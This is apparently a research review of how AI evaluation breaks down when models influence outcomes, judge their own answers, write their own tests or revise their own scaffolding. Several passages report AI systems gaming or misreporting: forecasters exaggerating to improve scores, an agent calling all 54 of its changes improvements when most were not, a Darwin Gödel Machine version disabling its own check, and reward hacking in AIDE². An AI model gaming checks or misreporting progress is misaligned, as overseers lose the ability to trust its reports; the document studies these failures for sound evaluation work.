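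This last method has a limitation in a loop. Suppose an outcome equals a direct effect h(x) plus bŷ, where ŷ is the prediction, and retraining continues until the predictions are exactly right on average. Then ŷ = h(x)/(1 − b). The predictions are now proportional to the direct effect, so they have no extra complexity for the method to exploit. As the tool's predictions improve, it becomes harder to tell from its records why they are accurate.

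Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these results on 200,000 samples with simulated outcomes based on US census data. They trained a second model to predict outcomes from the features and the recorded predictions, then applied it to the data that a new predictor would produce. When the original predictions were a fixed linear function of the features, including them increased the second model's errors. When the original predictions were rounded, were a more complex function of the features, or included even a little random noise, the second model did about as well as one trained on the new predictor's own data.

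The simulated data satisfied the theory's assumptions by construction: predictions changed outcomes but not features, and a prediction about one person had no effect on anyone else. An improvement loop can easily violate both. A model that writes its own problems changes the features as well as the outcomes, and training on one answer can change the model's answers to other questions.

### Harmful models that still discriminate well

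The radiotherapy example from van Amsterdam and colleagues shows how a model can score well even though using it causes harm. They measure success by the AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher forecast to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who doesn't, with ties counting half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a theorem for a simple setting with two groups of patients and an outcome that either happens or doesn't. The hospital used to treat everyone or nobody. It now treats only the group with the higher forecast, and the mix of patients stays the same. If the treatment doesn't make the outcome less likely in either group, the AUC cannot fall after deployment. When the outcome is survival, deployment does harm if it takes the treatment away from a group that benefited from it, and this can happen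 without the AUC falling.

The table gives invented figures for this case and for a drug that prevents heart attacks. Each group has 100 patients.

| Who receives the treatment | Outcomes in the higher-forecast group | Outcomes in the lower-forecast group | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiotherapy: everyone | 60 survive | 40 survive | 0.60 |
| Radiotherapy: slow-growing tumours only | 60 survive | 20 survive | 0.71 |
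| Heart drug: nobody | 40 heart attacks | 10 heart attacks | 0.70 |
| Heart drug: high-risk patients only | 20 heart attacks | 10 heart attacks | 0.60 |

The radiotherapy model's AUC rises when the model causes 20 more deaths within the follow-up period, and the heart model's AUC falls when it prevents 20 heart attacks. A hospital that judged both models by AUC would keep the harmful one and withdraw the useful one. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a self-negating case similar to the heart model, in which a prediction that a patient will return to hospital triggers follow-up care that prevents the return.

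A change in AUC can still be informative if the hospital knows its earlier policy. Suppose it previously gave nobody radiotherapy, then began offering it only to patients with a good prognosis. Only that group's survival could change, so a higher AUC would mean that the treatment had helped. In van Amsterdam and colleagues' simulations, the AUC of some harmful models rose even without extreme treatment effects, sometimes by more than 0.1. A model's performance on historical data does not guarantee that it will avoid such harm.

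Calibration is a more sensitive check here. A model is calibrated if outcomes occur as often as it predicts, so that 40% of the patients it gives a 40% chance of survival do survive. The radiotherapy model was calibrated when everyone received treatment, but after deployment only 20% of the patients it gives a 40% chance survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that in their setting, if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, then deploying it either left treatment unchanged or changed it only for patients on whom treatment has no effect.

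Retraining would remove this warning. A model refitted to the new data would forecast 60% and 20%, and would be calibrated with an AUC of 0.71. If the hospital kept a cutoff of 50%, using the model would still harm the same patients by leaving them untreated, and the next refit would change nothing.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, and learning from patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast. This would require reliable records of those decisions. Doctors may also have treated these patients because they seemed healthier than the model's inputs showed, in which case their survival would overstate the benefit of treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

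### Forecasters who gain from influence

So far, the predictions have influenced outcomes unintentionally. A forecaster who knows about this influence and wants a good score may use it deliberately, as the optimal coin model does when it exaggerates.

Suppose a forecaster publishes the chance p that a software release will ship on time, and a higher forecast attracts more staff, so the actual chance becomes 0.7 + 0.4(p − 0.7). The only forecast that matches the actual chance is the fixed point, 70%, which has an expected squared error of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Publishing 100% raises the actual chance to 82% and lowers the expected squared error to 0.18. This is the best possible score, even though the forecast is 18 points too high and the forecaster doesn't believe it.

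Oesterheld and colleagues prove bounds on how far such a forecast can be from the truth. For squared error and two outcomes, the error is at most the slope of the influence times the forecast's distance from 50%. Here that is 0.4 × 50 = 20 points, close to the actual error of 18. If the slope is below 1, the forecast's distance from the fixed point is at most this bound divided by one minus the slope. In the example, that is 33 points, and the actual distance is 30. In the paper's simulations with two outcomes, the worst errors reached the bounds for slopes up to 0.5. With steeper slopes, the errors became smaller again, because nearly any forecast then comes close to making itself true.

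A different proper scoring rule can make the error as small as the developer likes if there are only two outcomes and the slope has a known limit. But the rule must make accuracy far more important for some forecasts than for others. With a slope of 0.4 and a tolerance of 0.01, the rule in the paper makes the stakes near a forecast of two thirds about 110 times as high as near one half. An AI system trained with it might learn little about forecasts where the stakes are low. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every influence of a given strength.

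The usual loss for language models is also a proper scoring rule, but ordinary training treats the data as fixed at each update, so it doesn't reward the model for choosing which forecasts come true.

One possible remedy is to ask for a separate forecast for each possible decision. If the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision, each forecast has a fixed correct answer. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that the forecaster may still gain by lying.

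In an example adapted from earlier work, a manager chooses whichever of two plans has the higher forecast chance of success. The true chances are 50% for plan A and 25% for plan B. An honest forecaster leads the manager to choose A and has an expected squared error of 0.25. A forecaster who reports 20% for A and 25% for B leads the manager to choose B, which halves the chance of success. The forecast for B is exactly right, and its expected squared error is only 0.19 because the outcome of B is less uncertain than that of A. Since A is never tried, nobody discovers that its forecast was false. As in a self-confirming equilibrium, the manager's beliefs are correct about everything that happens.

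Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules cannot rule out this kind of incentive if decisions may depend on forecasts in any way. They suggest subtracting an estimate of how unpredictable the outcome was from the forecaster's error, which requires several outcomes for each plan that the manager tries. The honest forecaster and the liar then both have an expected error of zero, so lying no longer gives an advantage. The liar would do worse than the honest forecaster only if the manager sometimes tried plan A.

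### Forecasts that are calibrated and useless

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) returns to Morgenstern's doubt about public forecasting. It proves that a forecaster can always make calibrated forecasts when predictions influence outcomes but not features, even if outcomes change abruptly in response. As in Farina and Perdomo's random mixtures, the forecaster runs an online algorithm and then picks one of its past prediction rules at random for each new case. The algorithm here stays calibrated against any sequence of outcomes.

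The guarantee can cover many checks at once, such as whether forecasts are right on average for each of many groups. With a million observed outcomes and 100 such checks that each vary smoothly with the forecast, Perdomo's bound puts the average error on every check below about 0.021 with 95% confidence. For yes-or-no outcomes, passing the right set of checks also makes the forecasts performatively stable.

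Calibrated forecasts can still be nearly useless. In Perdomo's example, an event's chance is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is at most 50%, and one point below it otherwise, so no single forecast is correct. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and a number just above it is calibrated as closely as anyone could check, but has an expected squared error of about 0.25, the worst possible in the example. A forecast of 0% or 100% would have an expected squared error of only 0.01, because it would make the event almost impossible or almost certain.

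Choosing the forecast with the smallest error doesn't solve the problem either. If forecasting a patient's certain death or certain survival made that outcome happen, both forecasts would be equally accurate, and their scores would give no reason to prefer the one that keeps the patient alive.

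## Models as judges and authors of tests

A model that forecasts a bank run can affect its own score only by affecting the bank. A language model influences its evaluation more directly if it grades the answers, writes the questions or supplies the answer key.

### From grading answers to writing the test

Developers began using models as judges because human grading is slow and expensive, and a simple program cannot grade an essay. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes two basic methods. A judge can compare two answers to a question or score a single answer. Comparisons pick up smaller differences, but the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models. According to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), developers later used the same kind of verdict as a reward and as a filter for generated training data. A judge's mistakes can then affect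 both what a model learns and how well it seems to have learned it.

A developer who needs a new test can also have a model write the questions and the reference answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a study of self-improving agents, uses models in several roles at once. All its agents and judges come from one family of models. Human experts scored 15 of its 54 code-quality cases, and a model calibrated against those scores labelled the other 39. A judge that agrees with the labels is therefore mostly agreeing with another model.

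### Measuring self-preference

A judge that prefers its own answers may be right, because they may be better. Self-preference is only the undeserved part. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) measure it with the DBG score:

DBG = the model's win rate when it judges itself − its win rate according to a gold judgment

The gold judgment is the majority verdict of three other models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. In one comparison, it gave Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's answers a win rate of 54.5% against those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Qwen's win rate was 52.3% when Qwen was the judge and 50.0% when Llama was. Relative to the gold judgment, Qwen underrated itself by 2.2 points and Llama overrated itself by 4.5, although comparing only the two models' verdicts would suggest that each slightly favoured itself.

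Small models had higher scores than large ones in this study. Against the same Llama model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct overrated itself by 2.1 points and Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct by 41.7. The smaller model's score may be due largely to random choice rather than favouritism. A judge that chose at random would give itself a win rate of 50%, so if the model deserved to win only 5% of the time, it would score 45 points without favouring itself.

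Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, avoid this problem by comparing answers of nearly equal quality. Two other models scored 20 models' answers to 100 tasks, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25 on a ten-point scale. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. The researchers counted how often a judge chose its own answer in both orders, then subtracted how often it chose a designated answer in both orders when other models had written both answers.

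| Judge | Own answer chosen in both orders | Designated answer chosen in both orders | Self-preference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | 2.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.7% | 0.7% | about 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias. Llama-3.2-3B scored near zero but nearly always changed its choice when the answers switched places, so a score near zero doesn't make a model a good judge. Stronger models were not reliably fairer, which suggests that random choice explains part of the earlier pattern. The two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, twice the margin for calling a pair equal, so some of the measured preference could still be deserved.

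Other studies found a more uniform bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model that judged medical answers ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Without the grading rubric, seven of eight judges still showed the bias. Telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced the bias by about 8%, so hiding the names offers little protection. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) also found self-preference in every model it tested as a judge of text about images, though GPT-4o showed relatively little.

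A judge can favour its own answers even when they are unlabelled. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that language models can recognise their own text, and linked this ability to self-preference. *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) recounts that models better at recognising their text favoured it more, and that fine-tuning strengthened both tendencies. But recognition may not be necessary. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work that links self-preference to low perplexity, which means that judges favour text they find probable. This would also explain why judges sometimes favour models from their own family.

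A judge's bias cancels out when a developer compares two versions of a model, as long as it favours both equally. But if the newer version was trained on the judge's verdicts, it may have acquired more of whatever the judge favours, and the developer can then mistake the bias for progress.

### Attempts to remove the bias

When Chen and colleagues had a third model rewrite both sides' answers in the same style, Llama-3.1-8B's self-preference fell from 18.7 points to 7.2. Yang and colleagues instead had judges compare answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority verdict. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

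Barzdukas and colleagues altered the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct while it compared its own news summaries with those of GPT-3.5. One alteration reversed 97% of the choices in which the model had wrongly preferred its own summary, but also 87% of those in which it had rightly preferred it. The model therefore rejected most of the summaries of its own that it had previously chosen, whether or not they were better. Fine-tuning reversed 49% of the wrong choices and 11% of the right ones. A written reminder about the model's bias toward its own summaries reversed none of the wrong choices.

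### Tests written by models

A model can also gain an advantage by writing the test it takes. Yuan, Li and colleagues (*SILENCER*, 2025) had seven models write tests and then take them. Because the tests differed in difficulty, the researchers divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models. A model's self-bias is this ratio on its own test minus its ratio on a human-written test.

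The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the reference models average 60%, a bias of 0.103 equals about six percentage points. The researchers looked for the causes of the bias by letting each model supply one part of the test at a time.

| What the model supplied | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Wording only | 0.020 | 0.006 |
| Choice of questions only | 0.025 | 0.008 |
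| Answer key only | 0.092 | 0.054 |
| Sum of the three | 0.137 | 0.068 |
| Whole test | 0.103 | 0.058 |

The answer key matters most because a model tends to repeat its own mistakes. Suppose 12 of 100 answers in the key are wrong. If the model that wrote the key gives the same wrong answer to nine of these questions and an equally good model does so for five, the model that wrote the key scores four points higher. The three parts add up to more than the whole, perhaps because a model makes fewer mistakes in the key when it has also chosen the questions.

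The human-written tests were also an imperfect reference. Yuan and colleagues found signs that some models had trained on these tests, which raised those models' scores on them and made their self-bias look smaller.

*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of writing the questions from that of grading the answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 translated texts into English from languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara. The study then ranked the three translations of each text. The table shows how many places higher a model ranked when it wrote the questions or graded the answers itself than when the other two models did.

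| The model's role | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Grades translations of human-written texts | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Writes the texts and grades the translations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound, because every model gained more from both roles than from writing alone. Claude gained more from both roles than the sum of its separate gains, but Gemini and GPT-4.1 gained slightly less from both than from grading alone. The rows come from partly different texts, so small differences between them mean little. When given both roles, each model ranked itself first on average.

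The bias from writing seems to come from repetitive text. In Bemba and Aymara, 22.3% of Gemini's texts kept repeating the same phrases, and Gemini translated its own repetitive texts better than the other models did. When the researchers kept only the most varied quarter of each model's texts, the bias from writing fell for all three models and disappeared for Claude. When the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara, the bias from both roles together was at most 0.15 places. A developer testing a model in English may therefore see less bias from questions the model wrote than from answers it graded.

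These results are measured against the other models' rankings, which are a weaker reference than human judgment. However, when the models only wrote the texts, an independent translation metric scored the translations.

Yuan and colleagues reduced self-bias by combining tests from several models and having the models reword each other's questions and help correct each other's answer keys. The average bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009, and the correlation with human-written tests rose from 0.66 to 0.83. Much of the improvement comes from dilution, since each model writes only a fraction of the combined test. Combining tests does not remove mistakes that all the models make.

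### Judges that make the same mistakes

Models from different companies share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the three wrong answers. In a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may be harmless, because accurate models will also agree where the answer key is wrong.

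A model that judges answers by comparing them with its own accepts the mistakes it shares with the model it is judging. Kim and colleagues found that such judges therefore overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. They also underrate more accurate models, because they reject correct answers to questions they would have got wrong.

A panel of judges is supposed to cancel out individual mistakes, but this works only to the extent that the mistakes are independent. Let k be the number of judges and c the average correlation between their errors. If each judge's error has variance σ², the average of all k errors has variance σ²(1 + (k − 1)c)/k. The panel is therefore worth

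k/(1 + (k − 1)c)

independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured c for nine judges from seven companies, which had to decide whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority vote of 100 people counted as the right answer. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 votes. However many judges with this correlation a developer added, the panel could never be worth more than 1/0.391 = 2.6.

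The panel was right on 72.0% of the items. In Kohli's simulation, independent judges with the same individual accuracy reached about 94%. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. People's errors are also correlated, but less so, and Kohli's corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.8 votes.

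The best single judge scored 71.8% on this task, about the same as the panel, and beat the panel on two others. Similarly, in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. But a developer needs true labels to identify the best judge. Without them, a panel is a reasonable choice, since Kohli's nine judges averaged only 67.5% individually.

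Correlated errors also make measurements of self-preference less reliable. If the gold judges favor the same style as the model being measured, its undeserved preference for its own outputs will look deserved. Chen and colleagues checked their gold judgments against human judgments on 100 comparisons and found 74% agreement.

### How many human labels a judge can save

A developer could collect a few true labels and use them to measure the judge's error and correct its scores. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a limit on how much this can reduce the number of true labels needed when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates.

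Such a correction can change which model ranks higher. Suppose a judge answers 84% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and marks other models by whether they agree with it. Two newer models correctly answer every question the judge gets right and some that it gets wrong, for true scores of 88% and 92%. They disagree with the judge on 4% and 8% of the questions, so the judge gives them 96% and 92% and ranks the better model lower. An improvement loop that kept the higher-scoring model would keep the worse one.

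To correct the judge, the developer obtains true labels for a random sample of answers and has the judge mark a much larger number. The corrected estimate is

average true label + w · (average verdict on all answers − average verdict on the labelled answers)

If the labelled sample happens to contain too many answers that the judge approves, the second term lowers the estimate. The weight w depends on how informative the verdicts are, and setting w = 0 ignores them. Dorner and colleagues prove that when every score is yes or no, no unbiased method that uses only the labels and verdicts can be more precise than this one with the best weight.

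Let A be the share of the model's answers that are correct, and J the share of the judge's verdicts that are correct. By the theorem, if ½ ≤ J ≤ A, using the judge reduces the number of true labels needed by at most half, however many verdicts it provides.

Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right. The judge approves 800 of the right answers and rejects the other 100, along with all 100 wrong ones. The judge is therefore correct on 900 answers, so the model's accuracy A and the judge's accuracy J are both 0.9. Every approved answer is right, so labelling one adds no information. Half of the 200 rejected answers are right, but the verdict doesn't distinguish them from the wrong ones.

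Without the judge, the variance of one true label is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. With the judge, it is zero for approved answers and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the fifth that are rejected, so the average is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. For a standard error of one percentage point, the developer needs 0.09/0.01² = 900 true labels without the judge and 500 with it.

Dorner and colleagues prove the theorem by calculating the highest possible correlation between verdicts and true labels. A shorter argument resembles their proof for judges that give probabilities:

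1. Let h be the chance that an answer is right, given the judge's verdict on it. The variance that remains after the verdict is the average of h(1 − h).
2. Now use the verdict to guess whether each answer is right. The best guess is correct with an average probability of max(h, 1 − h). The best strategy must be to trust the verdicts, reverse them, call every answer right or call every answer wrong. These are correct with probabilities J, 1 − J, A and 1 − A, none of which exceeds A under the theorem's assumption.
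3. The quantity h² + (1 − h)² is a weighted average of h and 1 − h, so it cannot exceed the larger of them. It also equals 1 − 2h(1 − h). The average of 1 − 2h(1 − h) is therefore at most A, and the average of h(1 − h) is at least (1 − A)/2.
4. Without the judge, the variance is A(1 − A). The judge therefore leaves at least 1/(2A) of it, which is never less than half.

The number of labels needed is proportional to this variance. At A = 0.9, the developer still needs at least 1/1.8, or 56%, of the labels, as in the example.

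A judge can agree closely with human labels without reducing the number of labels needed. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, a judge that approves every answer agrees with the labels 90% of the time but provides no information. In experiments on multiple-choice questions and chatbot answers, Dorner and colleagues found that judges usually saved less than half of the labels, even when they were somewhat better than the model under evaluation. The exceptions were leading models that judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

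The limit does not apply when checking is much easier than solving. The paper proves that a judge that gives well-calibrated probabilities and has a tenth of the model's error rate could save up to 95% of the labels. A proof checker that makes no mistakes can measure how many proofs are valid without any true labels. For other tasks, the judge's bias can differ between versions of the model, so the developer of an improvement loop needs new true labels for each new version. The limit applies whenever that version has become more accurate than its judge.

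### Laboratories that use a model in its own evaluation

Claude judges produced some of Anthropic's figures on its own progress, such as the success rate on open-ended coding tasks. Anthropic also used Claude Opus 4.6, under time pressure, to debug the infrastructure used to evaluate it, as the commentator Peter Wildeford points out in a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) published the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks. The company acknowledged the risk that a misaligned model could "influence the very infrastructure designed to measure its capabilities".

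Opus 4.6 was then one of the judges that scored its successor, Claude Mythos Preview, on proofs for the USAMO, an American mathematics olympiad, according to a reference page on the model, *Claude Opus 4.6*. If Mythos Preview was better at writing these proofs than its judges were at marking them, Dorner and colleagues' limit would apply to any attempt to correct the scores with human marks.

*when the evaluator becomes the evaluated a critical analysis*, an essay on the system card, objects that Anthropic acknowledged that the debugging was circular but did not resolve the problem. The debugging could bias the result even if the model manipulated nothing. Developers are more likely to look for bugs when a score is surprisingly low than when it is surprisingly high, so even honest repairs will tend to raise scores. This risk is easier to control than a judge's preferences, because people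 can read every change to the code and search as hard for bugs that inflate scores as for bugs that lower them.

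## Measuring improvement from outside the loop

When a developer replaces the judge along with the model, a higher score may come from either change. The new judge may be more lenient, or it may detect good work that the old one missed. A developer who has kept the old model's answers and the old judge can separate the effect of the new model from the effect of the new judge.

### Scoring old and new systems with old and new judges

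Suppose each judge scores both systems.

| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 60 | 68 |
| New system | 63 | 72 |

A developer who scored each system only with the judge in use at the time would report a rise from 60 to 72. But the new system scores only 3 points higher than the old one under the old judge, and 4 points higher under the new judge. The change of judge accounts for the remaining 9 or 8 points, respectively.

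The new judge may give the larger estimate because it detects progress that the old judge missed, or because the new system has learned to produce answers that this judge scores highly. Chance could also explain a one-point difference. If each of the four scores came from 1,000 independent pass-or-fail verdicts, the standard error of this difference would be about 3 points, although having both judges mark the same answers reduces it.

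Rescoring takes little work if the developer saved the old answers. For agents that work with changing websites or software, the developer may have to run the old system again, and an old judge may no longer be available if another company supplied it.

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluator drift, a change in the criteria for judging updates, from the distortion that a fixed but biased evaluator can cause. Rescoring with a second evaluator measures the drift but cannot reveal a bias that both evaluators share.

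### Evaluators that adapt

A fixed test becomes less informative as systems improve. Once a system scores 98%, later versions have almost no room to show progress. A test of short answers also can't show that a system has learned to complete day-long projects. Shen, Burkhardt and colleagues (2026), in *who evaluates the evaluator*, observe that self-improving systems tend to plateau at a level that depends partly on how well developers measure improvement.

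*The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026) presents the Red Queen Gödel Machine, a system that improves agents and evaluators together. The system keeps the evaluator fixed during each phase and replaces it only if a new one does better on trusted examples with known answers. It then discards the old evaluator's scores to avoid mixing two standards, but measuring progress across phases still requires rescoring the earlier versions.

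*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) argues that evaluators should adapt because a model's answers become more alike as it improves. If every answer is clear and helpful, those criteria can no longer be used to decide which answer training should favour. DynamicRubric therefore generates new yes-or-no criteria based on the current answers to a prompt. A separate, frozen model checks each answer against the criteria, and the answer's score is the weighted share of criteria it meets.

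The model that writes the criteria earns a reward for separating the answers. If a share v of the answers meets a criterion, the reward is v(1 − v), which is zero if all the answers pass and highest, at 0.25, if half do. But reversing every verdict would leave this reward unchanged, so it doesn't favour criteria that identify the better answers. DynamicRubric therefore also trains on lists of already ranked answers, rewarding criteria that reproduce the ranking. An adaptive evaluator still needs outside information to determine which answers are better.

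WeChat Search, which handles tens of millions of such requests a day, now uses a model trained this way. Users searched more and stayed longer with it than with the previous model. This evidence comes from outside the training loop, though people may also search more when the first answer doesn't help.

When an evaluator's criteria change with the answers, a score of 80% in one round may mean something different from 80% in the next. Such an evaluator is better suited to training than to tracking progress, unless it scores old and new answers together.

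### When an agent reports its own progress

In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) compared three rules for deciding whether to keep an agent's changes. The agent edited a website to increase sign-ups. A simulator that the agent could not access calculated how many visitors would sign up, based on features such as text length and the number of steps. They tested each rule in three runs of six changes.

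The agent described all 54 changes as improvements, but 56% of them produced no gain or reduced sign-ups.

| What decided whether to keep a change | Highest sign-ups reached | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model that read the files and changes | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The simulator | 113.0 | 113.0 |

All runs started from about 33 sign-ups and improved a lot at first, because the original page had obvious faults. The agent then kept adding plausible features, such as customer testimonials, that made the page longer and reduced sign-ups. The stronger model accepted 40% of the changes that brought no gain and rejected 38% of the real improvements.

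The same judge made no mistakes on a second task, where the requirements, such as a form with exactly three steps, were visible in the files. Its mistakes on the first task were therefore probably due more to missing information about how visitors would react than to a lack of ability.

The third row has a built-in advantage because the simulator both selected the changes and measured the result, so its sign-ups could never fall. The simulator also rewarded the agent for removing email verification, a change the judge had rejected because it would let in unverified accounts. Real visitors might react differently from simulated ones, and three runs per rule are too few to establish how large the differences between rules are.

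### Self-revised code on new tasks

Agents that rewrite their own scaffolding often do better on the tasks they practised on. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tested whether these gains carry over to other tasks. They divided 89 command-line tasks into 45 for revising the scaffolding, 10 for choosing a version and 34 for the final test. Averaged over three models, the success rate on the final test was 63.2% both before and after revision. Each of the 34 tasks counts for about three percentage points, so the test could have missed a small gain.

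Making several attempts worked better than revising the scaffolding. When a model without access to the correct results chose the best of five attempts, average success on all 89 tasks rose from 68.2% to 72.3%. After five rounds of revising the scaffolding, it was 67.4%.

Revision helped much more in ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the agent has to discover by playing. With a budget of 2,000 actions, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with fixed scaffolding and 77.5 when it could revise its notes, skills and tools. But it made these revisions separately for each game, so the result shows better learning within a game, not that the agent would start the next game with an advantage.

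Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, divide the gain from revision into three parts:

total gain = overfitting + extra computation + remainder

Evaluators measure overfitting by disabling the shortcuts they find in the revised code and seeing how far the score falls. They measure the effect of extra computation by giving the original agent as much computation as the revised one uses. In one case, a revised agent solved seven more of 35 research-level mathematics questions than the original. Shortcuts accounted for four of the seven and extra computation for two, leaving one that neither explained. The revised agent did worse than the original on new questions.

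Across the 21 cases with a statistically significant gain, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain on average and extra computation for 14%. The remaining 32% is an upper limit on general improvement, because some shortcuts may have gone unnoticed. The method also needs extra test runs and a person to check what counts as a shortcut.

A hidden test may contain the same shortcut. In 21 of the 35 mathematics questions, one option stated that another option was correct but that a stronger result could be proved. That option was always the right answer, and all three revision methods discovered this pattern. On the hidden questions, one small model with revised scaffolding correctly answered all 53 that had such an option, but only 22 of the other 71. On its own, the overall score of 60% would have looked like good evidence of mathematical ability.

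The Darwin Gödel Machine raised its success rate on real software problems from 20% to 50% in 2025, but it had used results on those same problems to choose among its versions. In a separate experiment, one version earned a perfect score by disabling the check it was supposed to pass.

### AIDE² and its hidden grades

The company Weco tried to prevent this kind of overfitting in AIDE², which rewrites the code of an AI research agent. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two loops. In the inner loop, the agent works on research tasks with a fixed budget, sees a public score and submits one solution for each task. The agent's grade is the average score of those solutions on private data. In the outer loop, another agent reads the grades of earlier versions and proposes a rewrite, which AIDE² keeps only if it gets the best grade so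 far.

In eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, raising the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. A second run accepted two rewrites, and a third accepted four.

The final grade is probably somewhat too high because it is the best of many noisy grades. Weco therefore also tested the final version on four outside benchmarks that had played no part in the selection, and it matched or beat the engineers' agent on all four. One involved weather forecasting, which was not among the selection tasks. These results are stronger evidence than the grade, although Weco ran the comparison itself.

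Weco also tested for reward hacking on 38 combinations of a small program and a training task. The agents could make the program look faster when tested alone without speeding up the training task by as much. The original agent did this in 21 cases, the engineers' agent in 15 and the final version in 12, so the final version did better than the engineers' agent by only three cases.

The final version also included a fix to a scoring script that had failed a task's entire evaluation whenever a single test case crashed. Some of the higher grade may come from that fix. Weco could find out how much by rescoring the original agent with the fixed script.

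For improvement to accelerate, the new agent would also have to be better at improving agents. To test this, Weco had an intermediate version and the engineers' agent each run the outer loop three times for 50 steps. Their final grades averaged 0.780 and 0.782, respectively. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive and say that a decisive comparison would be prohibitively expensive.

### Agents trained with their own skill library

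Some agents build a library of written instructions, called skills, while their model is in training. A skill stays in the library if it helps the current model, and the developer then tests the model with that library. In *Evolving Together, Failing Apart*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when the library later changes but the model doesn't. They audited four training methods in six settings, using a language model to reword the skills, remove steps from them or make them misleading.

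In one setting, a text-based simulation of household tasks, the agent succeeded on 76.9% of tasks with its original skill library and 63.3% with no library. After the library was reworded in a way meant to preserve its meaning, the agent succeeded on 64.3%, losing 12.6 of the 13.6 points the skills had added. Across all six settings, the most harmful type of change lowered success by 5 to 13 points and removed 52–93% of the gain.

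Rewording changed the outcome of 13–23% of tasks, whereas repeating the same test changed only 6–8%. The models seem to have learned the wording of their skills as well as the content. But the language model that did the rewording may have dropped useful details, and choosing the worst of three noisy results makes the loss look somewhat larger. The audit measures how fragile the agents are but doesn't offer a way to make them less fragile.

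### RSI Bench

RSI Bench, which Scale AI released in December 2026, tests whether agents can do the individual research tasks that recursive self-improvement would require. As Yi and Gosai explain in *Introducing RSI Bench* (2026), about 60 researchers contributed 45 tasks, from choosing training data to building better evaluators. An agent receives a working solution and tries to improve it, using up to 12 hours of computation on an H100 chip. It can check its progress on a validation set as often as it likes, but a hidden test determines its score:

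score = (result − baseline)/(best possible result − baseline)

For example, if the original solution answers 11% of problems correctly and the agent's solution answers 74%, the agent has closed 63/89, or 71%, of the gap to 100%.

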